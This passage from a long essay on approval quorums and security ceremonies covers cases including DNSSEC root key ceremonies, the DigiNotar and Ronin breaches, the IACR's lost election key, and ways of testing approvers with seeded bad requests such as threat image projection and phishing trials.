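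ICANN planned to seek a return to normal in 2021, but the exception lasted until face-to-face ceremonies resumed in 2022, according to a timeline from NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group. The pandemic also delayed preparations to replace the root key, originally planned for 2021, according to the same timeline. ICANN generated a new key in 2023, then abandoned it because the manufacturer was discontinuing the hardware. The next key was due to sign for the first time in October 2026. Absent approvers can delay maintenance for years even if every urgent request goes through on time.

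Root key audits check whether people followed the rules, but they can't settle whether changing the rules was wise. IANA (2026) announced the sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions, for the period ending in November 2025. If there was one audit a year, that streak includes 2020. About two weeks before ceremony 41, ICANN had revised its rules to allow the new procedure, so an auditor could find that staff had followed the rules even though the volunteers were absent.

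### DigiNotar and the cards that stayed in

The root key protects a website's address. A certificate authority vouches for the website itself by signing a certificate that links the site's name to its cryptographic key. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities, and with some exceptions any of them can vouch for any site. An attacker therefore needs to break into only one. If a browser trusted 100 authorities and each had an independent 0.1% chance of a serious break-in per year, the chance of at least one serious break-in in a given year would be about 9.5%.

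In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. One covered Google's sites, and somebody used it to intercept the connections of about 300,000 internet users, nearly all in Iran.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in hardware security modules, and staff had to insert smart cards to activate them. The Dutch security company Fox-IT investigated the intrusion and explained that once a member of staff had activated a key and left it active, anyone who controlled the server connected to the module could sign with it from anywhere on the network. The intruder therefore didn't need to copy a key or steal a card.

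Fox-IT found signs that some keys had been active for long periods. The servers automatically produced signed lists of revoked certificates, which required an active key. DigiNotar had no records of when staff had used most of the cards, so nobody could establish exactly when each key was exposed.

The servers were in a well-protected room but were reachable from the company's management network. They also shared one Windows domain, the system that controls logins, so a single stolen administrator password could give access to all of them. Fox-IT concluded that the intruder had compromised all eight servers that issued certificates. Requiring three cards instead of one would have slowed key activation, but would have made no difference afterward if staff had left all three cards in place.

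At DigiNotar, inserting a card amounted to approving every request the server might send until somebody removed the card. The root ceremony avoids this because its laptop and module are not connected to a network, and staff deactivate the module before everyone leaves. Enough volunteers must also stay while the module is active, so they can watch the whole session they approve.

DigiNotar noticed the break-in on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the one for Google and did not warn the public. A user in Iran exposed that certificate in late August after Google's Chrome browser displayed a warning. Chrome had its own list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google, so it did not accept the certificate just because DigiNotar had signed it.

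The intruder had also tampered with logs, which DigiNotar stored on the breached servers, so nobody could reliably count the false certificates. Because browser makers could not safely block only the known ones, they stopped trusting the company altogether, and it was bankrupt by the end of September.

### Mistakes in the script

Browser makers now require a certificate authority to follow a written script when it creates a root key, and either to have a qualified auditor watch or to film the whole process. When an authority breaks the browsers' rules, it must explain the error in a public incident report. Some of these reports describe mistakes that a well-run ceremony would not have caught.

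The best-known group of incidents involved intermediate certificates. An authority's root key usually signs a few of these, which then handle everyday signing. In July 2020, Ryan Sleevi, who worked on Chrome at Google, pointed out that many authorities had given intermediates an extra permission by mistake. It let whoever held an intermediate's key state whether other certificates from the same root were still valid. If an authority revoked one of these intermediates, the holder could still sign a statement that it was valid.

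Revocation alone could not fix this, so the authorities also had to show that they had destroyed the keys. Some warned that replacing the intermediates quickly would disrupt their customers.

The authority could grant the extra permission without anyone breaking a ceremony rule, because the permission was part of the certificate it had planned to issue. Staff could read out every line of the script, insert the right cards and sign what they intended. An auditor who checks only whether the participants follow the script will miss an error in the script itself.

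A rehearsal can catch more of these errors if the authority runs the whole ceremony with a throwaway key, then has software and an outside expert examine the resulting certificate before anybody touches the real key. This still depends on someone knowing that the permission is dangerous. Many authorities made the same mistake independently, so experts from several of them might have approved the certificate.

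### Ceremonies in 2026

ICANN completed four root ceremonies in 2026, and the official records show no failed safe, postponement or missing quorum. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) lists the first on February 11, the date Foley (2025), IANA's cryptographic key manager, had announced the previous August. The others were on April 30, August 12 and November 12. These records might not show small departures from the script, which participants note in the annotated copy.

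Small departures from the script are common. The volunteer who described ceremony 57 for LACNIC said it was the first in their two years of service with no exceptions to the script. IANA requires a special committee to approve and document any deviation from its policy. A long list of minor exceptions suggests that the witnesses are paying attention, though it can also look careless. Ten years without any exceptions would be a reason to check whether anyone was recording them.

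Staff still test the safes close to the ceremony. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) includes separate scripts and footage for maintenance on each safe on April 29, the day before the signing. A jammed lock would again have left visiting volunteers waiting, but the signatures were not needed for another 62 days, and IANA had already set aside May 1 as a backup date. Testing the safes a week earlier would reveal a fault before the volunteers traveled, but the combination holders would have to come in twice.

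IANA's procedure requires a new module to sign a duplicate of the real request before it goes into service, which tests both the module and the volunteers' cards. Staff filmed acceptance tests around the February and November ceremonies. They also destroyed old modules at the two sites so that no one could use them to reach the key. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) records the destruction at El Segundo.

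During the replacement of the root key, staff have been signing for several possible outcomes in the same session. The logs in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) include signatures for continuing the replacement, pausing it and backing out. If the new key causes trouble, ICANN can pause or back out without gathering three volunteers at short notice. This is safe only because staff can specify the alternatives exactly in advance. A general approval to "do whatever is needed" would recreate the problem at DigiNotar.

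Many organizations could fly in outside volunteers for a few rare acts, such as replacing a master key or changing who is allowed to approve, though few could do so for every payment or software change. The volunteers gain nothing if the ceremony finishes on time, and their careers don't depend on pleasing the person who runs it. They can also warn the public if staff ignore them. An employee watching the broadcast may notice the same problems but has more to lose by speaking up.

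## Lost keys, absent approvers and pressure to lower the threshold

An organization with a strict quorum will eventually need something urgently while a key is missing or an approver is unreachable. It then usually makes an exception, perhaps by lowering the number of required approvals or letting one party approve on another's behalf. The exception tends to remain after the work is done because ending it is rarely anyone's most urgent task. ICANN's permission for staff to use absent volunteers' keys lasted about two years, though ICANN had published it. A forgotten exception is more dangerous because a thief may notice it before the organization does.

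Nobody can make an exception to a quorum that cryptography enforces. Losing one key too many then destroys access to whatever the quorum protected.

### The lost election key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an election for seven posts in the fall of 2025. Members voted through Helios, an online system that encrypts every ballot. Turner (2025), in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, reports that voting closed on November 16 and that decrypting the result required keys from all three trustees. Two supplied theirs, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his, in what the IACR called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

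*REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, explains why this kind of scheme fails if any trustee loses a key. Each trustee generates a secret number and publishes a matching public key. The system combines the three public keys into one, which encrypts the ballots. The decryption key is the sum of the three secrets. Nobody ever calculates this sum, and knowing two of the secrets isn't enough to work it out. The three researchers had pointed out before the IACR's election that this makes the scheme even more fragile than a single key, because there are more keys to lose and losing any of them prevents a count.

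The IACR voided the election and ran it again from November 21 to December 20, with the same candidates and voter list. Yung resigned as a trustee. This time any two of the three keys would be enough, and the trustees had to follow clearer written procedures for looking after them.

### Two keys instead of three

The change arguably weakened the rule. The IACR had required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude to learn the result or read individual votes, which any two can do under the new rule. heise online's *WTF* described the change as a slight weakening. If each key independently has a 5% chance of theft and a 5% chance of loss, the change makes capture about 58 times more likely and lockout about 20 times less likely.

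Two dishonest trustees could read how people voted, but they would have trouble announcing a false winner. Benaloh and his colleagues explain that outsiders can verify the result of such an election without any secret key, so the trustees mainly protect the secrecy of the votes. The old rule probably also protected secrecy less well than calculated, because trustees typically all run the same software from one supplier, and a doctored program could steal three keys about as easily as two. But people can still lose their keys one at a time, so requiring a third key added its full share of lockout risk.

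A reader commenting on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) argued for three of five. No two trustees could then decrypt anything, as originally intended, and the election would survive the loss of two keys. On the same 5% assumptions, three of five is safer than two of three against both theft and loss. It requires two more trustworthy people, however, and the IACR said that under its bylaws the three members of the election committee served as trustees. Two of three was therefore a reasonable correction for a vote that had to start quickly, but three of five would be a better permanent rule.

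A threshold scheme is also harder to set up. The trustees must exchange secret shares over several rounds, using code that even an expert may be uncomfortable reviewing during a ceremony. Benaloh and colleagues describe a simpler method for three trustees sitting around a table. Each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left, so everyone holds two of the three keys and any two together hold all three.

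They also describe a less visible way of weakening the rule, in which the organizer keeps copies of every key. Organizers have a strong incentive to do this because people are likely to blame them if a volunteer trustee loses a key. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, the trustees' devices opened only with their fingerprints, but the election administrator controlled the safes that held the devices. Officials also copied the keys onto thumb drives in case the devices broke, and put the drives in the same safe. Unless the drives had their own protection, anyone who could open the safe could bypass the trustees.

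### Ronin's leftover permission

The March 2022 theft from the Ronin bridge began with such an exception. Ronin is the blockchain behind the video game Axie Infinity, and its bridge held coins that players had brought over from Ethereum. Withdrawals needed approval from any five of nine computers called validators. Sky Mavis, the game's maker, ran four of them.

In November 2021, the network had more users than it could handle. According to Sky Mavis' *Back to Building* (2022), the company asked Axie DAO, an organization that ran another validator, for help distributing free transactions. Axie DAO put Sky Mavis on a list of parties allowed to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed Sky Mavis from the list.

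The attackers got into Sky Mavis's systems by deceiving an employee and took over its four validators, which left them one signature short. They used a Sky Mavis server to get the missing signature from Axie DAO, because the old permission still worked. On March 23 they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a digital dollar in two transactions. Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* puts the total value at $625 million.

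Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. It discovered the theft six days later, only after a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether.

From November onward, one company could meet Ronin's quorum by itself, although the published rule still required five of nine signatures. Revoking the permission in December would have forced the attackers to break into another organization's systems as well. In an update two days after it disclosed the theft, Sky Mavis blamed the small number of validators and promised to add more. More validators would help, especially if other organizations ran them, but they would help little if one company could still sign for a majority.

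Sky Mavis explained in its *Community Alert* (2022) that it had chosen a threshold of five of nine because some validators had fallen behind the blockchain or got stuck while catching up. It raised the threshold to eight after the theft. If each validator were independently out of action 20% of the time, an eight-of-nine rule would block withdrawals 56% of the time, compared with 2% for five of nine. If each were out only 1% of the time, eight of nine would block them about 0.3% of the time. An organization that wants a high threshold therefore has to make its approvers reliable first, or it will soon be under pressure to lower the threshold.

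### The dispute over Minuteman launch codes

The US Air Force may have neutralized a safeguard for years because it could have delayed a nuclear launch. Minuteman missiles had an electronic lock in addition to the two officers' keys, and the crew had to enter an eight-digit code to open it before the missile would accept a launch command. Higher command would in effect have been another approver if it alone had known the code.

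Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later campaigned to eliminate nuclear weapons. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set the code for their locks to eight zeros and that every crew knew it. Officers following the launch checklist had to make sure that nobody had dialed in any other digit. In his account, the command worried less about an unauthorized launch than that the locks might interfere with a real order. Robert McNamara, who had made sure the locks were installed when he was defense secretary, told Blair that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

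The command had some reason to worry about absent approvers. Blair (2014) describes declassified studies which found that a few Soviet weapons could have killed the US leadership and destroyed its means of sending launch orders. Presidents had responded by giving senior commanders authority to launch under certain conditions. If nobody had been left to send a code, a working lock would have prevented a launch.

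The Air Force denied the story, telling Congress that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used" to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered by citing Air Force manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the code switches would normally be set to 00000000, and the launch checklist had the crew turn the enabling switch without entering another code. A 1978 edition added a step for entering one. Blair also quoted the command's declassified history for 1977, which describes a program to let one of the two officers sleep on duty. To make this safe, the command had to remove the enabling code from the control center and send it only with a launch order. This timing fits the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*, which dates the crews' move to a single 24-hour shift to July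 1977.

The manuals and the history strongly support the main part of Blair's claim. If he quotes them accurately, the crews had the code in the control center until 1977, so the lock did not restrain them, whether the code was eight zeros or something harder to guess. The two-key rule still applied, so the lock would have mattered most against two officers who colluded or attackers who seized a control center.

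Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in violation of the two-person rule. In 1977 the Air Force officially allowed it, but added a lock that worked even if one officer was asleep. Relaxing a rule this way is better than ignoring violations, because a safeguard like the new lock replaces some of the lost protection.

### Break-glass access

The US Air Force's 2013 instruction allows only narrow exceptions to the two-person rule. Apart from emergencies, crews may deviate from the rule only where a weapon's own safety rules specifically authorize it. Team members must report any deviation to a supervisor at once. The exceptions don't cover war exercises, which keeps crews from getting used to working without the rule. During an alert, crews don't check the seals on aircraft before they start work, but they must check them afterward.

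Break-glass access, which lets one person in immediately and leaves the review for later, applies the same idea to software. Organizations need it because approvers may be asleep or traveling, and because a failure can disable the approval system itself. For example, if engineers must log in to approve a repair, nobody can approve a repair to a broken login service. Without an official emergency route, staff are likely to create an unofficial one that leaves no useful record, such as an administrator's password kept in a desk drawer.

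The emergency route can become the usual one without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose normal approval takes 40 minutes and emergency ("break-glass") access takes two. An engineer uses emergency access during an outage, and nobody objects. Next time, the engineer uses it for an impatient customer, and colleagues start doing the same. The people who review emergency access now have more cases and less time for each, so they question fewer of them. This makes the shortcut more attractive, and a thief who uses it no longer stands out among the routine cases.

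### Measuring how often people use it

The most useful figure is the share of all sensitive actions that go through the emergency route. Suppose a company's engineers carry out 400 such actions a month and use break-glass access for eight, or 2%. A year later they use it for 60, or 15%. The company should compare those 60 uses with a count of emergencies that doesn't rely on reports from the people using the route, such as the number of outages its monitoring software detected. If there were six outages and each needed two uses, 48 of the 60 uses had some other cause.

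Those 48 uses may all have been honest. The company can find out why people avoided normal approval by sorting them by team, hour and type of work. If most happened at night, when approval took hours, adding an approver to the night shift would help more than warning the engineers. If one person accounts for half of them, somebody should look at what that person was doing.

It also helps to measure how long each person kept the access after the emergency ended, how many uses someone other than the user reviewed within, say, two days, and how many uses reviewers judged unjustified. If reviewers approve all 60 uses, they may be rubber-stamping.

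A count of zero may mean that the route doesn't work or that people have found another way in. A planned drill can show whether the route works, but the company should count drills separately.

To limit misuse, an emergency route can let one person start an urgent repair but cut off their access after 30 minutes unless a second person joins. That is enough time to restart a failed service, but also enough to steal a secret, and reviewing the log the next morning won't get the secret back. The emergency route should therefore allow only the actions that repairs usually need. Reading or copying a master key, for example, should still require the full quorum.

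### Spare key holders and departures

A spare key holder reduces the pressure to make exceptions, provided the spare key works. A lost key can go unnoticed until somebody needs it, so each holder should regularly prove they can still use theirs, for example by decrypting a test message. Election trustees could do this just before voting opens, when replacing a key is still easy. They would also need backups in case somebody lost a key during the month of voting.

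When a key holder leaves, the organization has to cancel the old share and give a new one to a successor. It can easily cancel a password, but a share is a secret number, and nobody can be sure that a former employee has deleted it. Refreshing the shares, a technique from threshold cryptography, avoids this problem.

In a two-of-three scheme, the shares are points on a straight line, and the secret is the line's height at zero. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, so the shares at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16. To refresh them, the holders switch to a line that also starts at 7 but rises by 5, so the shares become 12, 17 and 22. If the third holder has left with the old share, 16, combining it with the first holder's new share, 12, gives 10 instead of 7. Real schemes use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, and the holders can refresh their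 shares without anyone learning the secret.

This works only if the remaining holders delete their old shares. Together, the former employee's 16 and a forgotten backup of the old 13 would still reveal the secret. Benaloh and colleagues describe refreshing for secure computers rather than people, and want each machine to prove that it has deleted its old shares. They also warn that removing holders without replacing them can eventually leave too few to act. A successor should therefore get a share before the old holder leaves, or as soon as possible afterward.

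The same goes for everything else a departing approver could do, including permissions other organizations granted, which were the source of Ronin's problem. Somebody needs to keep a list of these permissions, with an owner for each one.

### Exceptions that end by themselves

An exception should have an end date that software enforces, so that it expires unless someone decides to renew it. If Axie DAO had granted Sky Mavis a 30-day permission in November 2021, the permission would have expired before the end of the year, even if everyone had forgotten about it.

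A temporary exception can expire while people still need it and cause a second emergency. A warning a few days before it expires gives them time to renew it. Renewal should require the same approvals as the original exception, and the request should explain why the team can't yet return to the normal rule. If a team renews the same exception four times, the normal rule probably needs to change.

### Who may change the quorum

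Changing a quorum should take at least as many approvals as the quorum itself. Suppose three of five directors must approve a payment but any two can amend the policy. Two directors can then lower the requirement to two and approve an improper payment themselves, so the effective quorum is two.

The same rule should cover changes to who the approvers are. Going from three of five to three of nine keeps the threshold at three, but if each approver has a 5% chance of being captured, the chance of capturing a quorum rises from 0.12% to about 0.84%. Raising the threshold can also cause harm, because a few approvers could then block everyone else.

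A reader of Schneier's blog quoted an IACR bylaw that requires members' approval before any substantial change to the voting system. The IACR announced the rerun and started it on the same day, so members had no obvious chance to vote on the new threshold first. The board may have considered the change too small to count as substantial. A bylaw that named the threshold would have made clear whether changing it required members' approval.

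Sky Mavis raised Ronin's threshold from five to eight as soon as it learned of the theft, but did not say whether the other validators had to agree. If it didn't need their agreement, it could probably have lowered the threshold the same way. It later planned a system in which validators would approve large transactions and add or remove other validators.

Under a strict rule for changing the quorum, losing three of five approvers leaves the other two unable to approve payments or appoint replacements. The organization needs to agree on a recovery procedure while all five are still available. For instance, two approvers and an outside auditor together could appoint a replacement after a public 30-day delay, during which any existing approver, including one wrongly reported missing, could cancel the appointment. Drift's administrators had no such delay. Where cryptography enforces the quorum,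 the organization must also create the recovery shares before the loss, because no later vote can recreate them.

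## Testing approvers with deliberately bad requests

A drill can show whether an emergency route works and whether key holders still have their keys, but it is harder to find out whether approvers read what they approve. Suppose two approvers each handle 2,000 legitimate requests in a year, and one reads every request while the other reads none. Both approve all 2,000, so their logs show the same decisions. The review times might differ, but someone who opens a request and leaves it on the screen unread can appear as thorough as someone who studies it.

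Only bad requests can reveal a difference between the two approvers. If one request in 1,000 is bad, each approver sees about two a year, and the organization may never learn about the ones they approved. It can get more data by inserting test requests that are deliberately bad but harmless, and counting how many the approvers reject. Schwaninger and Wales trace this principle to a 1964 work by Donald Broadbent that discussed people who monitored radar or inspected industrial goods.

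### False weapons in X-ray images

Many airports test their baggage screeners this way during normal work. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it added one. The screener then has to examine the bag again without the false item, since the bag might also contain a real weapon. Airports typically add false items to between 1% and 4% of bags. This measures how well screeners detect threats. It also helps them by making threats appear more often, because people tend to miss things they rarely see.

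The largest analysis of the method's accuracy is probably that of Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, who studied 1.2 million false images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. Some false items are much easier to see than others, so a screener's score depends partly on luck. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. A test k times as long as one with reliability r has reliability:

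k · r / (1 + (k−1) · r)

Doubling the length of a test raises a reliability of 0.7 to 0.82. On average, the airport needed 125 images per screener over six months to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups, but the study recommends at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual.

The researchers also compared these scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the items. Those who were better at spotting false images were also better at finding real items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the false images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, enough to take a screener from 79% to about 85%. An earlier study by other researchers found this link in one data set but not in another.

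Average scores on the false images rose over the four years to around 90%. The screeners may have become more skilled or got used to the images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. Without a comparison group that saw no false images, the study can't show whether the method made anyone better at finding real weapons. The higher scores also made the test less informative, since nearly everyone was close to the maximum. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 images in the first half-year and 189 in the last.

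### Covert tests at US checkpoints

In 2015, news outlets reported that US airport screeners had failed 67 of 70 covert tests. WTVR's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015), a CNN story, reports that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security ran the tests at dozens of airports. In one test, according to Fortune (2015), a tester set off a metal detector, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. The department reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints.

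The department's inspector general, whose office ran the tests, completed his report that September. He called the results "disappointing and troubling", according to The Washington Times (2015), which gives the number of airports as eight rather than dozens. Investigators blamed technology and procedures as well as human error. The inspector general told Congress that the detailed results were classified (Roth, 2015), so the public can't compare the leaked figure with the final one. Citing an unnamed source, ABC News reported in November 2017 that screeners had failed roughly 80% of the tests in a later round.

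The sample was small, but if the 70 tests were a random sample, the true failure rate for tests of that kind would be between about 88% and 99%. The bigger uncertainty is how hard the tests were. Good Morning America quotes a former head of the TSA as saying that the testers knew the agency's procedures and could hide items in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could. The European covert tests varied in difficulty too, and the odds of passing in the hardest group were about an eighth of those in the easiest. The American results therefore don't mean that 95% of ordinary weapons got through, or that European screeners were better. Reports of how many bad requests an approver caught should also describe how well the testers had disguised them.

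### Phishing tests as teaching and as measurement

Many companies send employees fake phishing emails and show a page of advice to anyone who clicks. These tests are meant both to measure how easily employees are fooled and to teach them. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, that lets readers judge the two uses separately.

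The trial covered 19,789 employees and eight monthly rounds of emails in 2023. The hospital system randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Employees in four groups got different kinds of training after clicking a link, and those in the fifth saw only an error page. Employees also received the emails in different orders, so the researchers could separate the effect of training from the difficulty of each email.

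Training reduced the average failure rate by just 1.7 percentage points. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed 24% of them. People who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later than people who were offered one and didn't finish, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it many months before.

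Earlier trials also give little reason to expect much from this kind of training. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training after a failed test did not help and could make people more susceptible. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that training helped slightly, but according to Ho and colleagues it worked no better than an email warning of consequences for failing again. The benefit may have come mainly from a reminder that phishing exists.

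The content of the email mattered far more than training. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in an email about a suspended account, while 30.8% clicked the link in one about a change to the vacation policy. If a company used the vacation email in January and the account email in June, its failure rate would fall by 94% even if nobody had learned anything. To measure a change, the company has to keep the difficulty the same, or assign the tests at random and compare the results with those of an untrained group.

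Passing one test is also weak evidence that an individual is reliable. In the first month, 9.7% of the hospital system's employees failed, but by the eighth month 56% had failed at least once. Hundreds of them had avoided seven emails before falling for the last.

Approvers might learn more than these employees did, since checking requests is part of their job, while a phishing email only interrupts other work. But an organization shouldn't assume that a page of advice after each failed test will make them careful. The tests can still be worthwhile if managers act on the results. For example, if approvers catch altered amounts but miss altered account numbers, the organization can redesign the screen or have software compare the numbers.

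### How many tests are enough

Suppose an approver misses a share p of bad requests. If the tests are equally hard and independent, the approver has a (1−p)^n chance of rejecting all n of them. With a miss rate of 5%, the chance of rejecting all 59 of 59 bad requests is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. A perfect score on 59 tests therefore excludes a miss rate above 5% at 95% confidence, while a perfect score on 58 falls just short of that confidence level.

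| Miss rate to exclude | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The organization should choose the number of tests in advance, because testing until the score looks good gives a careless approver more chances to pass by luck. The result applies only to bad requests like those in the tests, so an approver who rejects 59 payments to unknown companies may still miss a false invoice from a real supplier.

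An approver who handles 2,000 requests a year is fairly easy to test, because making 3% of those requests deliberately bad would supply about 60 tests. A quorum that acts four times a year would need nearly 15 years to reach 59 tests, even with one test for every real request. Half of all the requests it saw would then be bad, unlike in normal work. If only 3% were bad, reaching 59 tests would take almost 500 years.

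A quorum that rarely meets could review dozens of simulated requests in a day, but the approvers would know it was an exercise. That would test whether they can recognize a bad request, but not whether they would look for one during a routine signing. One unannounced test during a rehearsal may be more useful. For instance, when rehearsing a root key ceremony with a throwaway key, staff could change one word in the list that participants compare with the screen. A single test provides little statistical evidence, but if nobody objects, the organizers have found a serious problem.

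Testing a whole quorum is harder still. If three approvers each missed 5% of bad requests independently, all three would miss the same request one time in 8,000. Showing directly that the combined miss rate was that low would take about 24,000 tests without a failure. Multiplying the approvers' individual miss rates requires far fewer tests but assumes that their misses are independent, which is rarely true within one company. A better test is to give all three the same seeded requests and record how often they miss the same ones, since even a few shared misses would suggest that the quorum is weaker than the multiplied rate implies.

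### Why an average hides the worst approver

Pooling results across approvers gives an organization more tests to work with, but it can hide one approver who never objects. Suppose 20 approvers each get three tests. Nineteen reject all of theirs, and one approves all three. Together they catch 57 of 60, or 95%. But if requesters can choose their approver, a dishonest requester will go to the colleague who never objects and succeed every time.

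If the software assigns approvers at random, the same requester succeeds about one time in 20, so the average is a better guide to the risk. A perfect score on three tests excludes only a miss rate above 63%. To exclude a miss rate above 5% for each of the 20 approvers, the organization would need at least 1,180 tests in total.

Finding the worst approvers takes fewer tests than proving that everyone is good. Someone who approves everything will fail the first test, and someone who misses half of all bad requests has a 97% chance of failing at least one of five. A small team could start with five tests per person, then give more to anyone who fails.

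The organization also has to count how many good requests each approver rejects, because somebody who rejects everything would pass every seeded test while stopping all work. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms because screeners also stop bags for harmless reasons, such as oversized bottles. An organization can include some unusual but legitimate requests among the tests to see whether approvers can tell them from bad ones.

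### The flawed patches sent to Linux

In August 2020, researchers from the University of Minnesota secretly tested the people who review changes to Linux, the widely used open-source operating system. They submitted "hypocrite commits", their name for patches (proposed code changes) that appeared to fix small faults but introduced new ones. According to an official timeline quoted in *Re*, a post to the Linux developers' mailing list (Machek, 2021), the researchers had used "false identities".

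The experiment became a scandal in April 2021, after people from the university sent more poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, took these for another experiment and banned the whole university from contributing. The university apologized. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says that the April patches were sent in good faith, and that the experiment had consisted of only four patches, of which one was valid and none got past review.

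Other developers had to check everything the university had contributed over the years. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that they reviewed 435 changes and found 349 correct and 39 in need of fixing. Most of the rest no longer mattered or had already been fixed. Sharma's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* puts the number of reviewers at more than 80.

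The experiment could never have justified that much work. Even if reviewers spotted the fault in all three bad patches, a sample that small is consistent with a miss rate of up to 63%. The researchers' question was still reasonable. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) pointed out that a real attacker would not publish a paper afterward and would most likely never be noticed.

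Another reader explained that workplace phishing tests are different because somebody senior authorizes them, and employees have usually accepted monitoring as a condition of using the company's systems. Nobody with authority over Linux had agreed to the Minnesota experiment. The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* now state that developers consent to receiving good-faith contributions but not deliberately flawed ones, and that research on developers needs their explicit agreement.

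An organization can get approvers' consent to testing without revealing when the tests will happen. It can tell them that about 3% of the requests they review will be tests and explain who will see the results. The airport's screeners knew about the false images, and their scores still predicted how well they found real objects. Linux maintainers could agree to a similar arrangement, but many reviewers are volunteers, and some would probably refuse to spend time on fake work.

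### Designing a seeded test

A deliberately bad request should do no harm even if every approver accepts it. A false payment can go to an account the company owns, and a request for secret data can point to a file of random numbers. Harmless tests are harder to design for software, because a deliberate flaw can be dangerous once somebody installs it. A test of code reviewers should therefore use a separate copy of the program that never reaches customers.

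The system that carries out requests should also block the test, in case someone prepared it incorrectly. If an approver gets 60 tests a year and accepts 5% of them, or three a year, and the block fails 1% of the time, one test will go through about every 33 years. That test should do nothing, because its contents are harmless. For cryptographic approvals, the test must also use a request that the real system would never accept. Otherwise the organization would be collecting valid signatures that a thief could submit later, as happened at Drift.

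Tests shouldn't require permanent exceptions in other defenses. UC San Diego Health had to set its email filters to let the fake phishing messages through. Two errors in those settings blocked tests for some employees, and a third let Microsoft's software open links before people did. The researchers had to remove the affected data. A similar exception in an approval system could let an attacker disguise a real request as a test, so it should cover only specific requests and expire after each test.

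At least two people outside the team under test should know the schedule. One of them must always be reachable, so that an alarmed approver doesn't cause the company to freeze its accounts or call the police over a test. The second is needed because anyone who alone knew the schedule could attempt a real theft and claim afterward that it was a test. Writing down each test beforehand and giving a sealed copy to an auditor also prevents this.

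The tests need to vary as real attacks do. Some can be obvious, such as a payment of ten times the invoice, to catch people who aren't reading at all. Others can copy past frauds, like a request from a real colleague's account or a small change to a familiar supplier's bank details. The organization should replace most tests regularly but repeat a few with new approvers to compare results from year to year.

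Nobody should be punished for a single miss. An approver who catches 95% of bad requests has a 64% chance of missing at least one of 20, so such a policy would eventually punish most good approvers. Approvers might also reject anything unusual to protect themselves. UC San Diego Health assured its employees that their test results would not affect their jobs. The European Union requires additional training for airport screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, which is reasonable if each score is based on enough tests. An approver who misses five out of five bad requests should probably stop approving until a manager finds out why.

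### Recognized tests and lost trust

Approvers may learn to recognize the tests instead of bad requests. According to Buser and colleagues, screeners at one airport thought that about a third of the false images looked unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate such images for visible flaws. In an approval system, the giveaway might be a test account that nobody uses for real work, or a test that always arrives on the first Monday of the month.

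This inflates the scores but doesn't necessarily make them useless. At the European airport, screeners caught a larger share of false images than of real objects, but those who caught more of the false images also caught more of the real objects. An organization can check its own tests by having a different team occasionally stage a more elaborate one. If approvers catch 95% of the routine tests and 40% of the elaborate ones, the routine score is a poor guide to how often they would stop a determined thief.

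More dangerously, an approver who sees a real attack may assume it is a test, reject it and tell nobody. The thief can then try another approver. Approvers should therefore report every suspicious request in the same way, and the organization should count a test as fully passed only if the approver both rejects and reports the request. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports let their company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, and that employees kept reporting over long periods.

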